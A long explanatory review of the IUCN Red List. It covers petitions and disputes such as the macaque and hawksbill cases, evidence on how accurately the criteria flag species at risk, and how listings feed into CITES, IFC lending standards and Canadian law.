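The whole process was designed to take about 13 and a half months. IUCN updated the procedure in June 2024, according to its *What's New* page. The committee had seven members and ruled on one petition in 2023, according to its annual report (IUCN, 2024). The committee also writes the guidelines that it interprets in disputes. Its members therefore know the rules well, but a petitioner who thinks a guideline conflicts with the criteria cannot take the objection to a separate body.

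The procedure came under commercial pressure over the long-tailed macaque, a monkey that laboratories use to test drugs and vaccines. The IUCN moved the species from Vulnerable to Endangered in 2022 because of a projected decline. The National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), a US lobby group, says it filed a petition in September 2023 and an expanded one in February 2024 (NABR 2024).

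The committee's ruling of June 2024, IUCN (2024), upheld the category but found serious faults in the assessment. The assessors had used a generation length of 13.9 years, partly based on captive animals, and the committee corrected it to 10. They had also calculated a 50% decline in a Cambodian reserve over ten years, apparently by comparing the first and last counts of a very uneven series. A curve fitted to all the counts gave a decline of just under 30%. At that rate, the reserve would lose about 66% of its macaques over three generations with the corrected generation length, 77% with the assessors' figure and 62% with the petitioners' figure of 9 years. All three losses are in the range for Endangered, so the dispute over generation length did not affect the category.

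The committee was less convincing about uncertainty. The researchers who counted the macaques had called the population stable because only 71% of their statistical replicates showed a decline, short of the usual 95%. The committee reasonably replied that the 95% standard mainly prevents false alarms and that the Red List must also avoid misses. But it described the result as 71% certainty of a reduction of more than 60%, if the decline continued. The 71% includes declines of any size, so the share of replicates with a decline that steep cannot exceed 71%. The committee did have other grounds for suspecting a large decline. For example, the reserve was unusually well protected, so macaques elsewhere were probably doing no better.

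It ordered a new assessment within eight months, with a table of evidence for each region, a range of plausible categories and no words such as "insidious". If the assessors did not deliver an acceptable one, the species would return to its previous category. The new assessment, published in October 2025, inferred that the population had already fallen by 50 to 70% over the past 30 years, according to Aarhus University, whose researcher Malene Friis Hansen led the work. Mongabay's *IUCN upholds long-tailed macaques' endangered status after complaint* (2025) reports that an internal IUCN investigation found no breach of the conflict-of-interest policy. The lobby group still objected, and alleged that the new assessors might have a conflict too.

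### The hawksbill dispute

Some disagreements are about the criteria themselves and can't be settled by petition. The best-known concerns the hawksbill turtle. The *Resolution on Hawksbill Sea Turtles and the Convention on International Trade* recounts that the IUCN moved the species from Endangered to Critically Endangered in 1996, and that the decision was challenged at the 1997 CITES meeting in Harare.

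The IUCN's turtle specialists reviewed and defended the listing. In *Status Justification for Listing the Hawksbill Turtle (Eretmochelys imbricata) as Critically Endangered*, Meylan and Donnelly (1999) concluded that the world population had fallen by at least 80% over three generations (105 years) and would continue to decline. Only five regional populations still had more than 1,000 females.

In *The path from grey literature to Red Lists*, Mrosovsky and Godfrey (2008) objected that the listing relied on unpublished reports that outsiders could not obtain. The IUCN's documentation rules are meant to prevent this, although better access to the reports can't make a count from the 1890s more reliable.

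A more fundamental objection was that a large decline is not the same as a high risk of extinction. Godfrey and Godley (2008), in *Seeing past the red*, argued that a system is flawed if it can give a sea turtle numbering in the millions the same risk as a species with a few survivors. Webb (2008), in *The dilemma of accuracy in IUCN Red List categories*, argued that criterion A responds more to the loss of historical abundance than to the danger of extinction. The arithmetic gives this some support, since a loss of 80% over 105 years is about 1.5% a year, and at that rate a population of a million would take about 900 years to fall to one animal.

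Real declines are rarely steady, and a turtle that takes decades to mature can't recover quickly if hunting increases. Criterion A measures decline in such species over a long period to catch them early. But hunting that ended long ago can also keep a species in a high category, so the label "Critically Endangered" may overstate the immediate danger.

Webb proposed that assessors first label the species "critically declined", which nobody could dispute if the numbers were sound, and then judge separately whether the decline put it at risk of extinction. This would answer the complaint, but it would probably fail the conditions that Akçakaya and colleagues later set out. It could change the categories of many species at once, and it would mainly move species to lower threat categories, whereas a new criterion has to reduce uncertainty or move some species to higher ones.

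The hawksbill is still Critically Endangered. The green turtle, another long-lived species that people hunted for centuries, had been listed as Endangered since 1982. According to SWOT's *The Conservation Status of Green Turtle Populations Worldwide*, long-term monitoring showed a slow recovery, and the specialists published a new assessment in October 2025. SWOT now gives the green turtle's category as Least Concern.

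## How well the criteria identify species at risk

If the hawksbill turtle survives, that won't show it was never close to extinction, because its listing may have saved it. If governments ban trade in a species after the IUCN lists it as Critically Endangered, and the species survives, the category may have been right and the ban effective, or the species may never have been in danger. Akçakaya and colleagues accept that a listed species' survival can't refute the prediction of its extinction risk, so following species after their assessment isn't enough to test the Red List.

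A listed species' survival is only weak evidence that the listing was wrong, even if no conservation effort saved it. Under criterion E, a species with a 10% probability of extinction within 100 years qualifies as Vulnerable. If 100 species each had exactly that probability, about 90 would still exist a century later, and all 90 would have been listed correctly. Researchers therefore have to compare extinction rates across many species, or find species whose fate a listing could not have affected.

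### Birds that died out less often than expected

*Rates of movement of threatened bird species between IUCN Red List categories and toward extinction* (Brooke, Butchart and colleagues, 2008) tracked how the world's bird species moved between categories from 1988 to 2004. It did the same for Australian birds from 1750 to 2000, using historical accounts of habitats, invasive species and sightings. The study then compared these movements with those expected if every species listed under any criterion faced the extinction risk that criterion E sets for its category.

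Most of the rates broadly matched those implied by criterion E. The exception, according to *Analysing biodiversity and conservation knowledge products to support regional environmental assessments*, was that far fewer bird species went from Critically Endangered to Extinct than the criterion implies. Brooke and colleagues estimated that the extinction rate was about half the implied rate in Australia and about a tenth of it worldwide. For 100 Critically Endangered species, criterion E implies about 50 extinctions in ten years, while a tenth of that rate would mean about 5.

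Conservation explains part of the gap. Brooke and colleagues estimated that it may have cut the number of bird extinctions worldwide from 19 to 3. If so, the worldwide shortfall without conservation would have been less than twofold, similar to the Australian one. Rescue programmes can hardly explain the Australian gap, since few existed for most of those 250 years. Without conservation, the extinction risk of "Critically Endangered" birds may therefore be roughly half the probability in criterion E, which is a small error for a rule that mostly works without a model of extinction.

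### Species that died out before the Red List existed

In an experiment by Keith and colleagues (2004), eight assessors judged 18 pairs of birds and mammals, each made up of an extinct species and a surviving one. The experiment avoids the problem of rescue because the extinct species had died out before any Red List existed. The assessors used only data from before the extinction. According to Akçakaya and colleagues, they put the extinct species in high-threat categories and the surviving ones in low-threat categories. Because the species in each pair were related, the assessors couldn't have done this merely by knowing which kinds of animal are prone to extinction.

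Eighteen extinctions are too few to estimate a low miss rate precisely. If the criteria missed 15% of all species heading for extinction, assessors would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18 (0.85¹⁸). The even split between extinct and surviving species also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. A false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about one false alarm among 18 survivors, but 500 among 10,000 safe species.

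The passenger pigeon is a useful test because it was so abundant. Billions lived in North America in the nineteenth century, but hunting and forest clearing had wiped them out in the wild by the end of the century. Stanton (2014), in *Present-day risk assessment would have predicted the extinction of the passenger pigeon*, applied the modern criteria to the historical record and found that the bird would have counted as threatened long before it disappeared from the wild. Criteria C and D, which require a small population, could not have given an early warning because neither applies until fewer than 10,000 mature individuals are left.

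Both tests depend on well-documented extinctions. A beetle species that died out before anyone studied it can't be in the sample, so retrospective tests probably make the criteria look better than they are for obscure species.

### Simulated extinctions

Researchers can simulate a species' population year by year as it declines to extinction without conservation action. They work out the species' Red List category from its current population size, range and recent decline, and measure how long before extinction it first counts as threatened. IUCN (2022) calls this interval the "warning time", a term it takes from Stanton and colleagues.

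*Detecting extinction risk from climate change by IUCN Red List criteria* (Keith and colleagues, 2014) found that, in models, the Australian frog *Assa darlingtoni* qualified as threatened 40 to 80 years before extinction, depending on which data the assessors had. Many researchers had doubted that the criteria would give much warning of slow threats such as climate change. Keith and colleagues deliberately chose a short-lived species that could decline severely without meeting criterion A. If such a frog loses 90% of its population over 80 years at a steady rate, it loses only 25% in any ten years, which is below the 30% that criterion A requires for Vulnerable. They credited the early warning mainly to the combination of criteria, since a shrinking range or a small population can trigger a listing when the rate of decline does not.

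In *Warning times for species extinctions due to climate change*, Stanton, Shoemaker and colleagues (2015) tested more species by simulating reptiles and amphibians that live only in small parts of the United States over 100 years of severe climate change. When they could apply all the criteria, the median warning time was 62 years, and it was more than 20 years in 99% of the simulations that ended in extinction. Half of those simulated populations died out within 20 years of becoming Critically Endangered, so conservationists who wait for that category may start too late.

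The researchers then withheld data by applying one criterion at a time. Warning times became substantially shorter, although more frequent assessments restored about a decade of warning. The shorter warning times are probably closer to what happens with most poorly known species, which assessors can often judge under only one criterion and may not reassess for ten years.

IUCN also cites Pearson and colleagues (2014), who found that present-day facts such as population size and occupied area can predict extinction risk from climate change for North American reptiles and amphibians. Their study and Stanton's used the same species and climate projections, so they are not independent confirmations.

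*Red List criteria underestimate climate-related extinction risk of range-shifting species* (2025) is less encouraging. It used simulated species with varied life histories to test the IUCN's guidance on using models to project the effects of climate change, and found that the criteria underestimated the risk to species whose ranges were moving. A likely reason is that some of these models map where the climate will be suitable, but animals may not reach a new area or survive in scattered pieces of the old one.

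Simulations all rest on the same theory of population dynamics as the criteria, so they can't reveal a danger that the theory leaves out. Warning times also come only from simulated species that died out, so they measure how early the criteria list a species that goes extinct, but not how many safe species the criteria would also list.

### Agreement with other measures of risk

Comparisons with other rating systems are weaker evidence, because two systems can share the same mistake. O'Grady, Burgman and colleagues (2004), in *Correlations among extinction risks assessed by different systems of threatened species categorization*, ranked 55 species and subspecies, mostly vertebrates, under the IUCN criteria and two American systems. The rank correlations between the systems were moderate, from 0.58 to 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings.

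The researchers also compared each ranking with the probability of extinction within 100 years that population models predicted. The correlations were only 0.28 to 0.37. The models are themselves uncertain, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the result gives little support for using the categories to decide which of two threatened species is in more danger. The criteria seem better at separating species in serious trouble from safe ones than at ranking those in between.

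### Fish that managers intend to reduce

The best-known complaint about false alarms came from fisheries. Under the 1994 criteria, a decline of 20% over ten years or three generations made a species Vulnerable. The 1996 Red List therefore classed the Atlantic cod and the haddock as Vulnerable, though many millions of each remained. At the IUCN's congress that year, members questioned whether the system suited commercially exploited marine species.

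A simple model shows why fishery scientists objected. If a stock has *N* fish and its habitat can support *K*, the stock grows each year by roughly

*rN*(1 − *N*/*K*)

where *r* is the growth rate when fish are scarce. This growth is the surplus that boats can catch without shrinking the stock. With *K* at one million and *r* at 0.2, the surplus is zero in an unfished stock, 18,000 a year at 900,000 fish, and 50,000 a year at 500,000. It is smaller again below that. A manager who wants the largest lasting catch would therefore halve the stock on purpose. If that took less than three generations, the 1994 rules would have made the fish Endangered because the plan had worked.

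The 2001 revision of the criteria raised the lowest threshold to 30% and introduced lenient thresholds, under A1, for declines whose causes are reversible, are understood and have ended.

| Decline over three generations | 1994 rule | A1 since 2001 | A2 since 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Vulnerable | Not threatened | Not threatened |
| 50% | Endangered | Vulnerable | Endangered |
| 60% | Endangered | Vulnerable | Endangered |
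| 85% | Critically Endangered | Endangered | Critically Endangered |

The revision reduced the problem but did not remove it. A stock that managers have halved is still Vulnerable under A1, and it may not qualify for A1 at all, because A1 requires the cause of the decline to have ceased. Boats continue to catch fish after the stock has settled at its target size, so an assessor could say that the cause has ceased only by naming it as "overfishing" rather than "fishing". The false alarm would end once the stock had been stable for three generations, because there would be no recent decline to measure.

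Later comparisons suggest that such false alarms are rare in practice. *Coherent assessments of Europe's marine fishes show regional divergence and megafauna loss* (Fernandes et al., 2017) examined the status of 1,020 European species. Where fisheries agencies had independently assessed the same species, they considered none of the threatened ones sustainably fished. However, a stock can be overfished long before it is at risk of extinction, since it can be too small for a good catch and still contain millions of fish. The comparison therefore shows that the criteria didn't list sustainably fished species, but not that every listed species was at risk of extinction.

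In *Seventy years of tunas, billfishes, and sharks as sentinels of global ocean health*, Juan-Jordá, Murua and colleagues (2022) calculated a yearly index of extinction risk from Red List criteria and found that it responded closely to fishing. The risk to tunas and billfishes rose for more than half a century, then fell as management improved, while the risk to sharks, which few authorities manage well, kept rising. If criterion A reacted mainly to healthy stocks being fished down to their target level, better management would not have reduced the risk so clearly.

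### Ordinary fluctuations that look like declines

Many populations rise and fall without any lasting trend. If surveyors start in a good year and finish in a bad one, a stable species can appear to have declined enough to qualify under criterion A.

The chance is easy to estimate for a simple case. Suppose the natural logarithm of a stable population varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that counts are typically within about 30% of the average. The probability of an apparent decline of at least *d* is then

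P = Φ(ln(1 − *d*) / *s*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *s* is the error in the measured change. If surveyors compare only two counts, *s* is 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. If they fit a line through 11 yearly counts, *s* falls to about 0.29.

| Apparent decline over ten years | Chance from two counts | Chance from a line through 11 counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20% (Vulnerable in 1994) | 30% | 22% |
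| At least 30% (Vulnerable since 2001) | 20% | 11% |
| At least 50% (Endangered) | 5% | 0.8% |

Raising the lowest threshold from 20% to 30% removes about a third of the false alarms when surveyors have two counts, and using every count removes about half of the rest. The calculation treats each year as independent, but real populations often have several good or bad years in a row, which makes a false trend more likely.

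Connors, Cooper and colleagues (2014) ran a more realistic test in *The false classification of extinction risk in noisy environments*, simulating stable and declining populations with errors and fluctuations like those in real data on a broad range of animals. If crowding did not affect population growth, they expected false alarms about 40% of the time and misses about 60%, with ten years of data and a threshold of 30%. Both errors became less common with higher thresholds, longer records or populations that tend to return to a stable level. Results were most reliable for large, long-lived animals.

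Akçakaya and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that classifications under criterion A are robust to high levels of uncertainty. The results support this for long records and steep declines, but not for a 30% decline over ten years, the threshold that separates Vulnerable from not threatened for short-lived species. The IUCN has partly addressed this problem. Since 2011 its guidelines have covered the use of statistical models fitted to longer series of counts to calculate declines in highly variable species, but this only helps species that have been counted for that long.

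### Small islands and thin records

False alarms also arise on land. According to *Insular threat associations within taxa worldwide*, recent studies have found that assessments under the criteria tend to overestimate the risk to most species that live on only one island, because their ranges are naturally tiny even when the species are common. Criterion B should prevent this by requiring evidence of risk beyond a small range. But a small island has few separate locations, and some of its habitat is nearly always shrinking, so even a common snail can easily meet both of these further conditions.

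Missing records can make a range look smaller than it is. Plant assessors often rely on herbarium specimens, which are dried plants labelled with the date and place of collection. Nic Lughadha, Walker and colleagues (2018) point out in *The use and misuse of herbarium specimens in evaluating plant extinction risks* that each specimen can add at most one grid cell of 4 km² to the area of occupancy. A plant needs at least 500 specimens before its measured area can reach the 2,000 km² limit for Vulnerable, and most species have only a few. Assessors who use only records that already have map coordinates in online databases may overstate the number of threatened species by 50%. They can also underestimate risk by including records of garden plants or of sites where a city has since replaced the forest.

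Nic Lughadha and colleagues also tested five quicker methods on plants that already had a full Red List assessment. The simplest method agreed with the full assessment on whether a species was threatened in 82% of cases, and a machine-learning model agreed in 90%. These figures measure only agreement with the full assessments, so they don't show whether those assessments are right.

### Edgar's objection

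Graham Edgar, a marine ecologist at the University of Tasmania, considers failing to identify species at risk a much bigger problem than raising false alarms. In his 2025 paper, *IUCN Red List criteria fail to recognise most threatened and extinct species*, he questions whether the criteria can work for species without data on population size and trends, which include most marine animals. Edgar also suggested measuring all declines over one fixed period instead of adjusting the period to each species' generation length.

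The World Economic Forum's *As oceans warm, these species edge closer to extinction* (2023) describes surveys of Australian reefs, led by Edgar, in which researchers examined population trends for 1,057 common fishes, corals, seaweeds and invertebrates. Between 2008 and 2021, 57% of the species declined. About 300 species, or 28% of the total, declined by more than 30%, which the researchers considered enough to qualify as threatened. A later study of Australian reefs, announced by the Centre for Marine Socioecology, identified 82 species that had declined by more than 30% in a decade.

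Some of these species might not be listed as threatened, because a global assessment covers a species' whole range and some of them also live outside Australia. Even without any underlying change, chance fluctuations would make about half of the species show some decline, so 57% is only slightly more than expected. But ocean heatwaves struck these reefs during the period, and the declines were concentrated among cooler-water species, which chance fluctuations would not explain.

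The reef data also support the claim in Edgar's title less well than they first seem to. The researchers applied an existing Red List threshold to conclude that these species would be threatened, so here the criteria work once somebody has counted the animals. But few people count or assess them. Great Southern Reef's *Hidden Losses* reports that Olivia Johnson and colleagues found no Red List assessment for around 80% of the common shallow-reef invertebrates they studied. New thresholds would not help these species unless somebody assessed them.

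Some species have records so poor that the criteria may never identify them. French naturalists collected the smooth handfish, a small bottom-dwelling fish, in Tasmania in the early nineteenth century, and nobody has reported it since. The IUCN listed it as Extinct in 2020 but changed this to Data Deficient the next year. Formal records list only 10 Australian invertebrate species as extinct, while estimates of the true number since 1788 range from about 1,500 to 57,000.

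Akçakaya and colleagues reply that the criteria don't need population counts. Assessors can use a species' range under criterion B, a tiny range and a serious threat under D2, or habitat loss and the spread of a threat under A. They therefore think every species should fit at least one criterion or be Data Deficient. They also reject measuring declines over a fixed period, because this would hide slow but severe losses in long-lived species such as turtles.

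The reply about missing counts is weaker. It shows that assessors can list a species without counting it, as they could the invented stream frog, but not how often this works. Assessors can use satellite images to see that the forest around a frog is shrinking, but they can't see most of the sea floor this way. And if they list a species as Data Deficient, the listing correctly records the lack of data, but any risk to the species remains unidentified.

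Work on insects supports Edgar's concern. Researchers in Finland and Sweden used records of more than 33,000 species of insects and other arthropods to examine how assessments could cover more invertebrates. The University of Helsinki's *Insect conservation stalled by absence of risk assessments* reports a major risk that traditional methods will misclassify rare insects, because even a severe decline is hard to detect. *Moving towards better risk assessment for invertebrate conservation* argues that even the most ambitious monitoring would give reliable population sizes and ranges for only a fraction of species. It recommends adapting the criteria to quantities that researchers can measure now, with statistical methods that use scattered sightings.

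The people who defend the criteria are rarely outsiders. The 2026 reviewers, who have ties to the IUCN, also helped produce much of the favourable evidence. David Keith led the studies of the extinct pairs and the Australian frog, Reşit Akçakaya co-wrote the study of warning times, and Stuart Butchart co-wrote the study of bird movements. This doesn't make their results wrong, and few other people know the system well enough to test it. But a test by researchers not involved in the Red List would be more convincing, especially if they chose the species themselves.

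### Where anyone knows the error rates

No study gives a false-alarm rate or miss rate for the Red List as a whole. The available figures come from particular groups of species and particular methods, and most measure only one kind of error.

| Group | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | Extinctions of Critically Endangered birds were 2 to 10 times rarer than criterion E implies, partly because of conservation | Few among the extinct birds and mammals in 18 pairs, too small a sample for a precise rate |
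| Reptiles and amphibians with small US ranges | Unknown | In simulations, 99% of extinctions came with more than 20 years' warning if all criteria were usable |
| European marine fishes | None among species that fisheries agencies had also assessed, if "at risk" means overfished | Unknown |
| Animals with ten years of counts and a 30% threshold | About 40% in simulations | About 60% in simulations |
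| Plants known from specimens | Up to 50% too many threatened species if assessors use only records with coordinates | Unknown |
| Insects, most marine invertebrates and fungi | Unknown | Unknown, probably high |

Assessment gaps are largest in the groups that contain most species. According to *The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law*, assessors have covered 90% of terrestrial vertebrates but only 2% of known invertebrates and 0.5% of known fungi and protists. Researchers could learn more about how often the criteria miss species at risk by surveying a random sample of insect species intensively for a decade or two, then comparing the results with the categories that assessors would have assigned from the sparse data available at the start.

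## What follows when a species is listed

A Red List category obliges nobody to act. When the IUCN moved the emperor penguin to Endangered, no fishery had to close and no government had to spend money. Treaties, national laws and lenders' policies set their own consequences for extinction risk, and some require a separate assessment of that risk before the consequences apply.

### Why the IUCN separates risk from priorities

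According to the IUCN guidelines, governments and funds deciding which species to help first have to consider costs, logistics and the chances of success as well as extinction risk. A species may need help even if it is not threatened, and saving a threatened one may be unaffordable.

Suppose a fund has $1 million to spend. It could protect a Critically Endangered frog and lower the frog's probability of extinction within a century from 90% to 80%. Or it could protect five Vulnerable shrubs and lower the probability for each from 10% to 2%. The frog project would save 0.1 species on average, and the shrub project would save 0.4. A fund that chose by category alone would pick the frog and save a quarter as many species.

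The IUCN's members made this separation policy at their congress in Bangkok. In a resolution on the uses of the Red List, IUCN (2004) asks governments to use the data when deciding which species to protect, but opposes any automatic link between a category and conservation action. One reason is that a category doesn't identify the threat or the remedy, and a law needs both to protect a species. For example, a ban on exporting a frog doesn't stop a fungus that is killing it. Another reason is that automatic measures can harm the species they are meant to help. IUCN asks governments to check for such effects before they prohibit harvesting or trade. It also warns that protection can hinder research, including the collection of specimens.

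IUCN's *Guidelines for Appropriate Uses of Red List Data* gives examples of misuse. One is a national law that bans all trade in every threatened species. Well-regulated trade can help some of these species, for instance by giving landowners a reason to keep the habitat, and some people depend on the trade for their living. Another misuse is adding a species to the CITES lists when international trade does not threaten it.

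### CITES has its own criteria

CITES regulates international trade in species through three appendices. Appendix I bans commercial trade in about 1,100 species. Appendix II allows trade in many more, but the exporting country must certify that the trade is legal and does not harm the wild population. A single country can use Appendix III to ask others to help control trade in a species it already regulates.

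One of the 185 member parties to CITES has to propose a species before it can enter Appendix I or II, whatever its Red List category. The party must submit the proposal at least 150 days before a conference, with data on the population and the trade. Two-thirds of the parties that vote must then support it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025).

The parties are supposed to judge proposals against the treaty's own criteria, which CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)* sets out. For Appendix I, trade must affect the species or be capable of affecting it, and the species must meet at least one of three biological criteria:

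- The wild population is small and shows at least one further sign of risk, such as a decline or large fluctuations.
- The species has a restricted range and shows at least one further sign, such as fragmentation or shrinking habitat.
- The population has undergone a marked decline.

The structure of the CITES criteria resembles the Red List's. A species has to meet only one criterion, but each of the first two requires more than one condition to be met. Unlike the Red List, CITES offers its numbers only as examples.

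| | Red List | CITES Appendix I |
|---|---|---|
| Small population | Fixed limits, up to 10,000 mature individuals if the population is also declining | Under 5,000 individuals, as a guideline for some slow-breeding species |
| Decline | At least 30% to 90% over 10 years or 3 generations, depending on category and cause | To between 5% and 30% of the historical level, or by at least 50% over 10 years or 3 generations |
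| Exploited fish | Same thresholds as for other species | Usually to between 5% and 20% of the historical level |
| Moving to a lower level | After five years below the thresholds | To Appendix II, subject to safeguards; monitoring over at least two intervals between conferences before complete removal |

The flexible numbers in CITES avoid the false alarms that fishery scientists complained about on the Red List. CITES does not normally count a planned, legal reduction as a decline if it leaves the species safe. Exploited fish that have lost less than half of their historical numbers are also of little concern under CITES, unless the recent decline has been extremely fast.

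But flexible numbers also make it easier for a party to argue against a listing. At the 2025 conference in Samarkand, the European Union and Panama proposed adding all freshwater eels of the genus *Anguilla* to Appendix II. The parties had already added the European eel in 2007, a year before the IUCN listed it as Critically Endangered, according to FishSec's *Proposal to list all Anguillid eels under Appendix II of CITES rejected* (2025). The main argument for adding the rest was that customs officers can't easily tell the species apart. The treaty allows a species to be listed for that reason even if it is safe itself.

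Opponents replied that some of the other eel populations were healthy, that rapid tests could identify the species and that a listing would hurt livelihoods. According to the Sustainable Eel Group, which campaigned for the proposal, Japan also argued that the American and Japanese eels did not meet the criteria for decline. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 27 November 2025* (2025) records 35 votes for the proposal and 100 against, with 8 abstentions. The proposal needed 90 votes to pass.

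The same conference added 77 species to the appendices and listed the whale shark and all manta and devil rays in Appendix I, so the parties do accept strict controls on valuable animals. But they vote only on proposals, and no one is required to propose the species most at risk.

### Threatened species that the trade treaty leaves out

Challender, Cremona and colleagues (2023) measured the gap in *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List*. They started with the 38,245 species listed as threatened or Near Threatened in an early 2020 version of the Red List, and searched the assessments for relevant threats, terms such as "commercial use" and information on whether people used the species locally or sold it abroad. This left 21,745 species, which they classified as likely to be threatened by international trade, unlikely to be, or having too little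 information to tell.

They put 2,211 species in the first group. CITES covered 1,307 of these (59%) and left out 904, of which 370 were Critically Endangered or Endangered. Ray-finned fishes made up a quarter of the 904, and many of the others were tropical timber trees, palms, sharks and rays. The parties to CITES added many sharks in November 2022, so fewer sharks are now left out.

The number of species that trade threatens could be as high as 8,796, because another 6,585 species had too little information to tell. Some of the 904 may not belong on the CITES lists, since trade may affect only one small population of a species or be a minor threat compared with the loss of its forest. The researchers present their list as a starting point for the treaty's scientific committees, which would test each species against the CITES criteria.

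Challender and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how proposals arise. Governments usually propose species from their own territory, campaign groups draft proposals and look for a government to submit them, and famous animals attract more support than obscure ones. A computer can rerun the researchers' sorting method whenever the Red List changes, which would give the parties a regular list of candidates. The CITES Standing Committee had the method on its agenda in 2023.

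Protection under CITES doesn't guarantee safety either. The 1,307 covered species were still likely to be threatened by trade, though some may have been added to the treaty too recently for the controls to work. The researchers warn that controls can also do harm by speeding up the harvest or removing a reason to conserve the species. Local and national use, which CITES does not regulate, threatened four times as many species as international trade did.

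### A lender that uses the categories directly

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, ties its rule much more closely to the Red List. Its sixth performance standard, on biodiversity, is one of the conditions it sets for clients (IFC, 2012). Many commercial banks have adopted the same standards, and by about 2016 those banks accounted for over 70% of international project finance debt in emerging markets.

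A company that wants a loan for a mine or a dam has to find out whether the site is "critical habitat". The IFC's 2019 guidance gives numerical tests for four of the five kinds:

| What the site contains | Test |
|---|---|
| A Critically Endangered or Endangered species | At least 0.5% of the world population and at least 5 reproductive units, such as breeding pairs |
| A Vulnerable species | The same, and losing the site would move the species to Endangered or Critically Endangered |
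| A species with a restricted range | At least 10% of the world population and at least 10 reproductive units |
| A migratory or flocking species | At least 1% of the world population regularly, or at least 10% in times of environmental stress |
| A highly threatened ecosystem | At least 5% of the world extent of a type that qualifies as Endangered or Critically Endangered |

The fifth kind, places important for evolution, has no numerical threshold. The first two rows of the table belong to a single kind. As on the Red List, meeting any one test is enough.

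If the site qualifies, the company can go ahead only if it shows that no workable alternative exists in less sensitive habitat, and that the project will not measurably harm the features that made the site critical or reduce the population of any Endangered or Critically Endangered species over a reasonable period. The company must also monitor the results over the long term and plan for a net gain in those features.

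For the invented stream frog, which is Endangered, the tests are easy to meet. Its sites fall in 14 grid cells, so if the frogs are evenly spread, each cell holds about 7% of them. A dam that flooded a single cell would be in critical habitat if that cell held at least five breeding pairs. Nobody has ever counted the frogs, so the company would still have to survey the cell.

While the sei whale was Endangered, an area of sea could pass the first test by holding 225 mature whales, which is 0.5% of the world's total of about 45,000. Now that the species is Vulnerable, the area qualifies only if losing it would make the species Endangered again, or if it passes another test, such as regularly holding 1% of the population (450 whales). A company planning an offshore gas field is therefore somewhat less constrained, although the IUCN based its decision only on extinction risk.

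This comes close to the automatic link that the IUCN advises against, but here the category triggers an investigation of the site, and the measures depend on what the investigators find. The IUCN recommends using Red List data as a key input to environmental impact assessments, provided that somebody also surveys the site.

In a submission on the standard, the campaign group Bank Information Center (2026) argues that the rule is too weak and that companies rely too heavily on offsets, which compensate for damage in one place by protecting or restoring nature in another. It wants the IFC to require "no loss" from a project, whereas the present rule allows losses that a company makes up elsewhere. A stricter rule would protect more sites, but it would also make every false alarm in the Red List more burdensome.

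### Scientists assess and the cabinet decides

Canada's Species at Risk Act of 2002 puts the split between assessment and action into law. An independent scientific committee, known as COSEWIC, assesses species with criteria adapted from the IUCN's. The federal cabinet then decides whether to add them to the legal list:

1. The committee sends its assessment to the environment minister, who has 90 days to publish a planned response.
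2. Once the cabinet has formally received the assessment, it has nine months to list the species, refuse, or return the assessment for further information. If it refuses, the government must publish its reasons.
3. If the cabinet does nothing in those nine months, the minister must list the species as the committee advised.
4. For species in the higher-risk categories, a listing makes it an offence to kill, harm or capture them, at least on federal land and in the case of aquatic species and migratory birds. The government must also prepare a recovery strategy.

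The third step means inaction favours the species. But the nine months begin only when the cabinet formally receives the assessment, and the government largely controls that date. It has held some assessments for years while consulting the people a listing would affect.

In the Act's first years, the cabinet accepted the committee's advice for most species, but Mooers and colleagues (2007) found a bias against listing marine and northern species, and Findlay and colleagues (2009) found that harvested species were less likely to be listed. In 2005 the government refused to list the Cultus Lake and Sakinaw Lake populations of sockeye salmon, which the committee considered endangered. Both populations swim among more abundant sockeye, so protecting them would have restricted a valuable fishery. In 2006 the government also refused to list the Atlantic cod of Newfoundland and Labrador.

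The cabinet may have been right to refuse, since the Act allows it to consider social and economic costs. Those costs affected its decision but not the committee's assessment, which called the cod endangered despite the consequences for the fishery, and anyone could compare the two. If the committee's assessment had closed the fishery automatically, the fishing industry would have had a strong reason to dispute the science, and a weakened assessment would have been much harder to spot than an open refusal.

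### The Christmas Island pipistrelle

The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a bat weighing a few grams, lived on a single Australian island in the Indian Ocean. Researchers recorded its decline for about fifteen years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Surveyors find the bat common across the island |
| From 1994 | Further surveys show its range and numbers shrinking |
| 2001 | Australia lists it as endangered under national law |
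| 2004 | The government publishes a recovery plan |
| 2006 | Australia moves it to critically endangered |
| January 2009 | Researchers find four bats in the last known communal roost |
| 1 July 2009 | The environment minister approves an attempt to catch bats for captive breeding |
| August 2009 | The team detects one bat but can't catch it; the last recorded call is on 26 August |
| 2017 | The IUCN lists the species as Extinct |

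The assessment worked reasonably well. Australia recognised the bat as endangered eight years before its last recorded call, and raised its category while some bats could still be caught. The national listing had some legal force and led to a recovery plan. But neither the listing nor the plan committed the government to start captive breeding if the population fell to a set level. The minister approved the rescue almost three years after the bat was moved to critically endangered, and nearly six months after researchers had found the four bats.

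One difficulty was that nobody knew what was killing them. Possible causes included introduced ants, an introduced snake and disease. An assessor can list a species from its symptoms, but a manager has to know the cause to remove the threat, and on Christmas Island the search for it used up time. A captive colony would have given managers more time even while the cause was unknown.

An earlier rescue might have failed too. Nobody had bred this species in captivity, and catching bats from a small population could have hastened its extinction. But a rescue was least risky when the bats were numerous, and the risk grew with every year of further monitoring. Martin and colleagues (*Acting fast helps avoid extinction*, 2012) use the case to argue that managers must decide while they still have a chance to act.

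### What the separation protects, and what it costs

The dispute over the long-tailed macaque shows how much pressure an assessment can attract even when it has no direct legal effect. If classifying a species as threatened automatically banned trade in it, companies would have a reason to contest the listing of every valuable species, and campaigners would have an equally strong reason to push for it.

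Separating the listing from the response also makes it easier to be precautionary. Assessors can reasonably list a species on suspicion when a false alarm takes only some attention and a little money. If a false alarm would close a fishery, they will probably want stronger evidence and so miss more species at risk. Users for whom mistakes have different consequences can also respond differently to the same category. A fund might pay for a survey as soon as a species becomes Vulnerable, while a government might close a fishery only for a Critically Endangered one.

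The drawback is that a correct warning may lead to no action. The 904 traded species outside CITES had Red List assessments, and so did many species that no fund has ever supported. Those who benefit from delay don't need to dispute the assessment, because they can ignore it.

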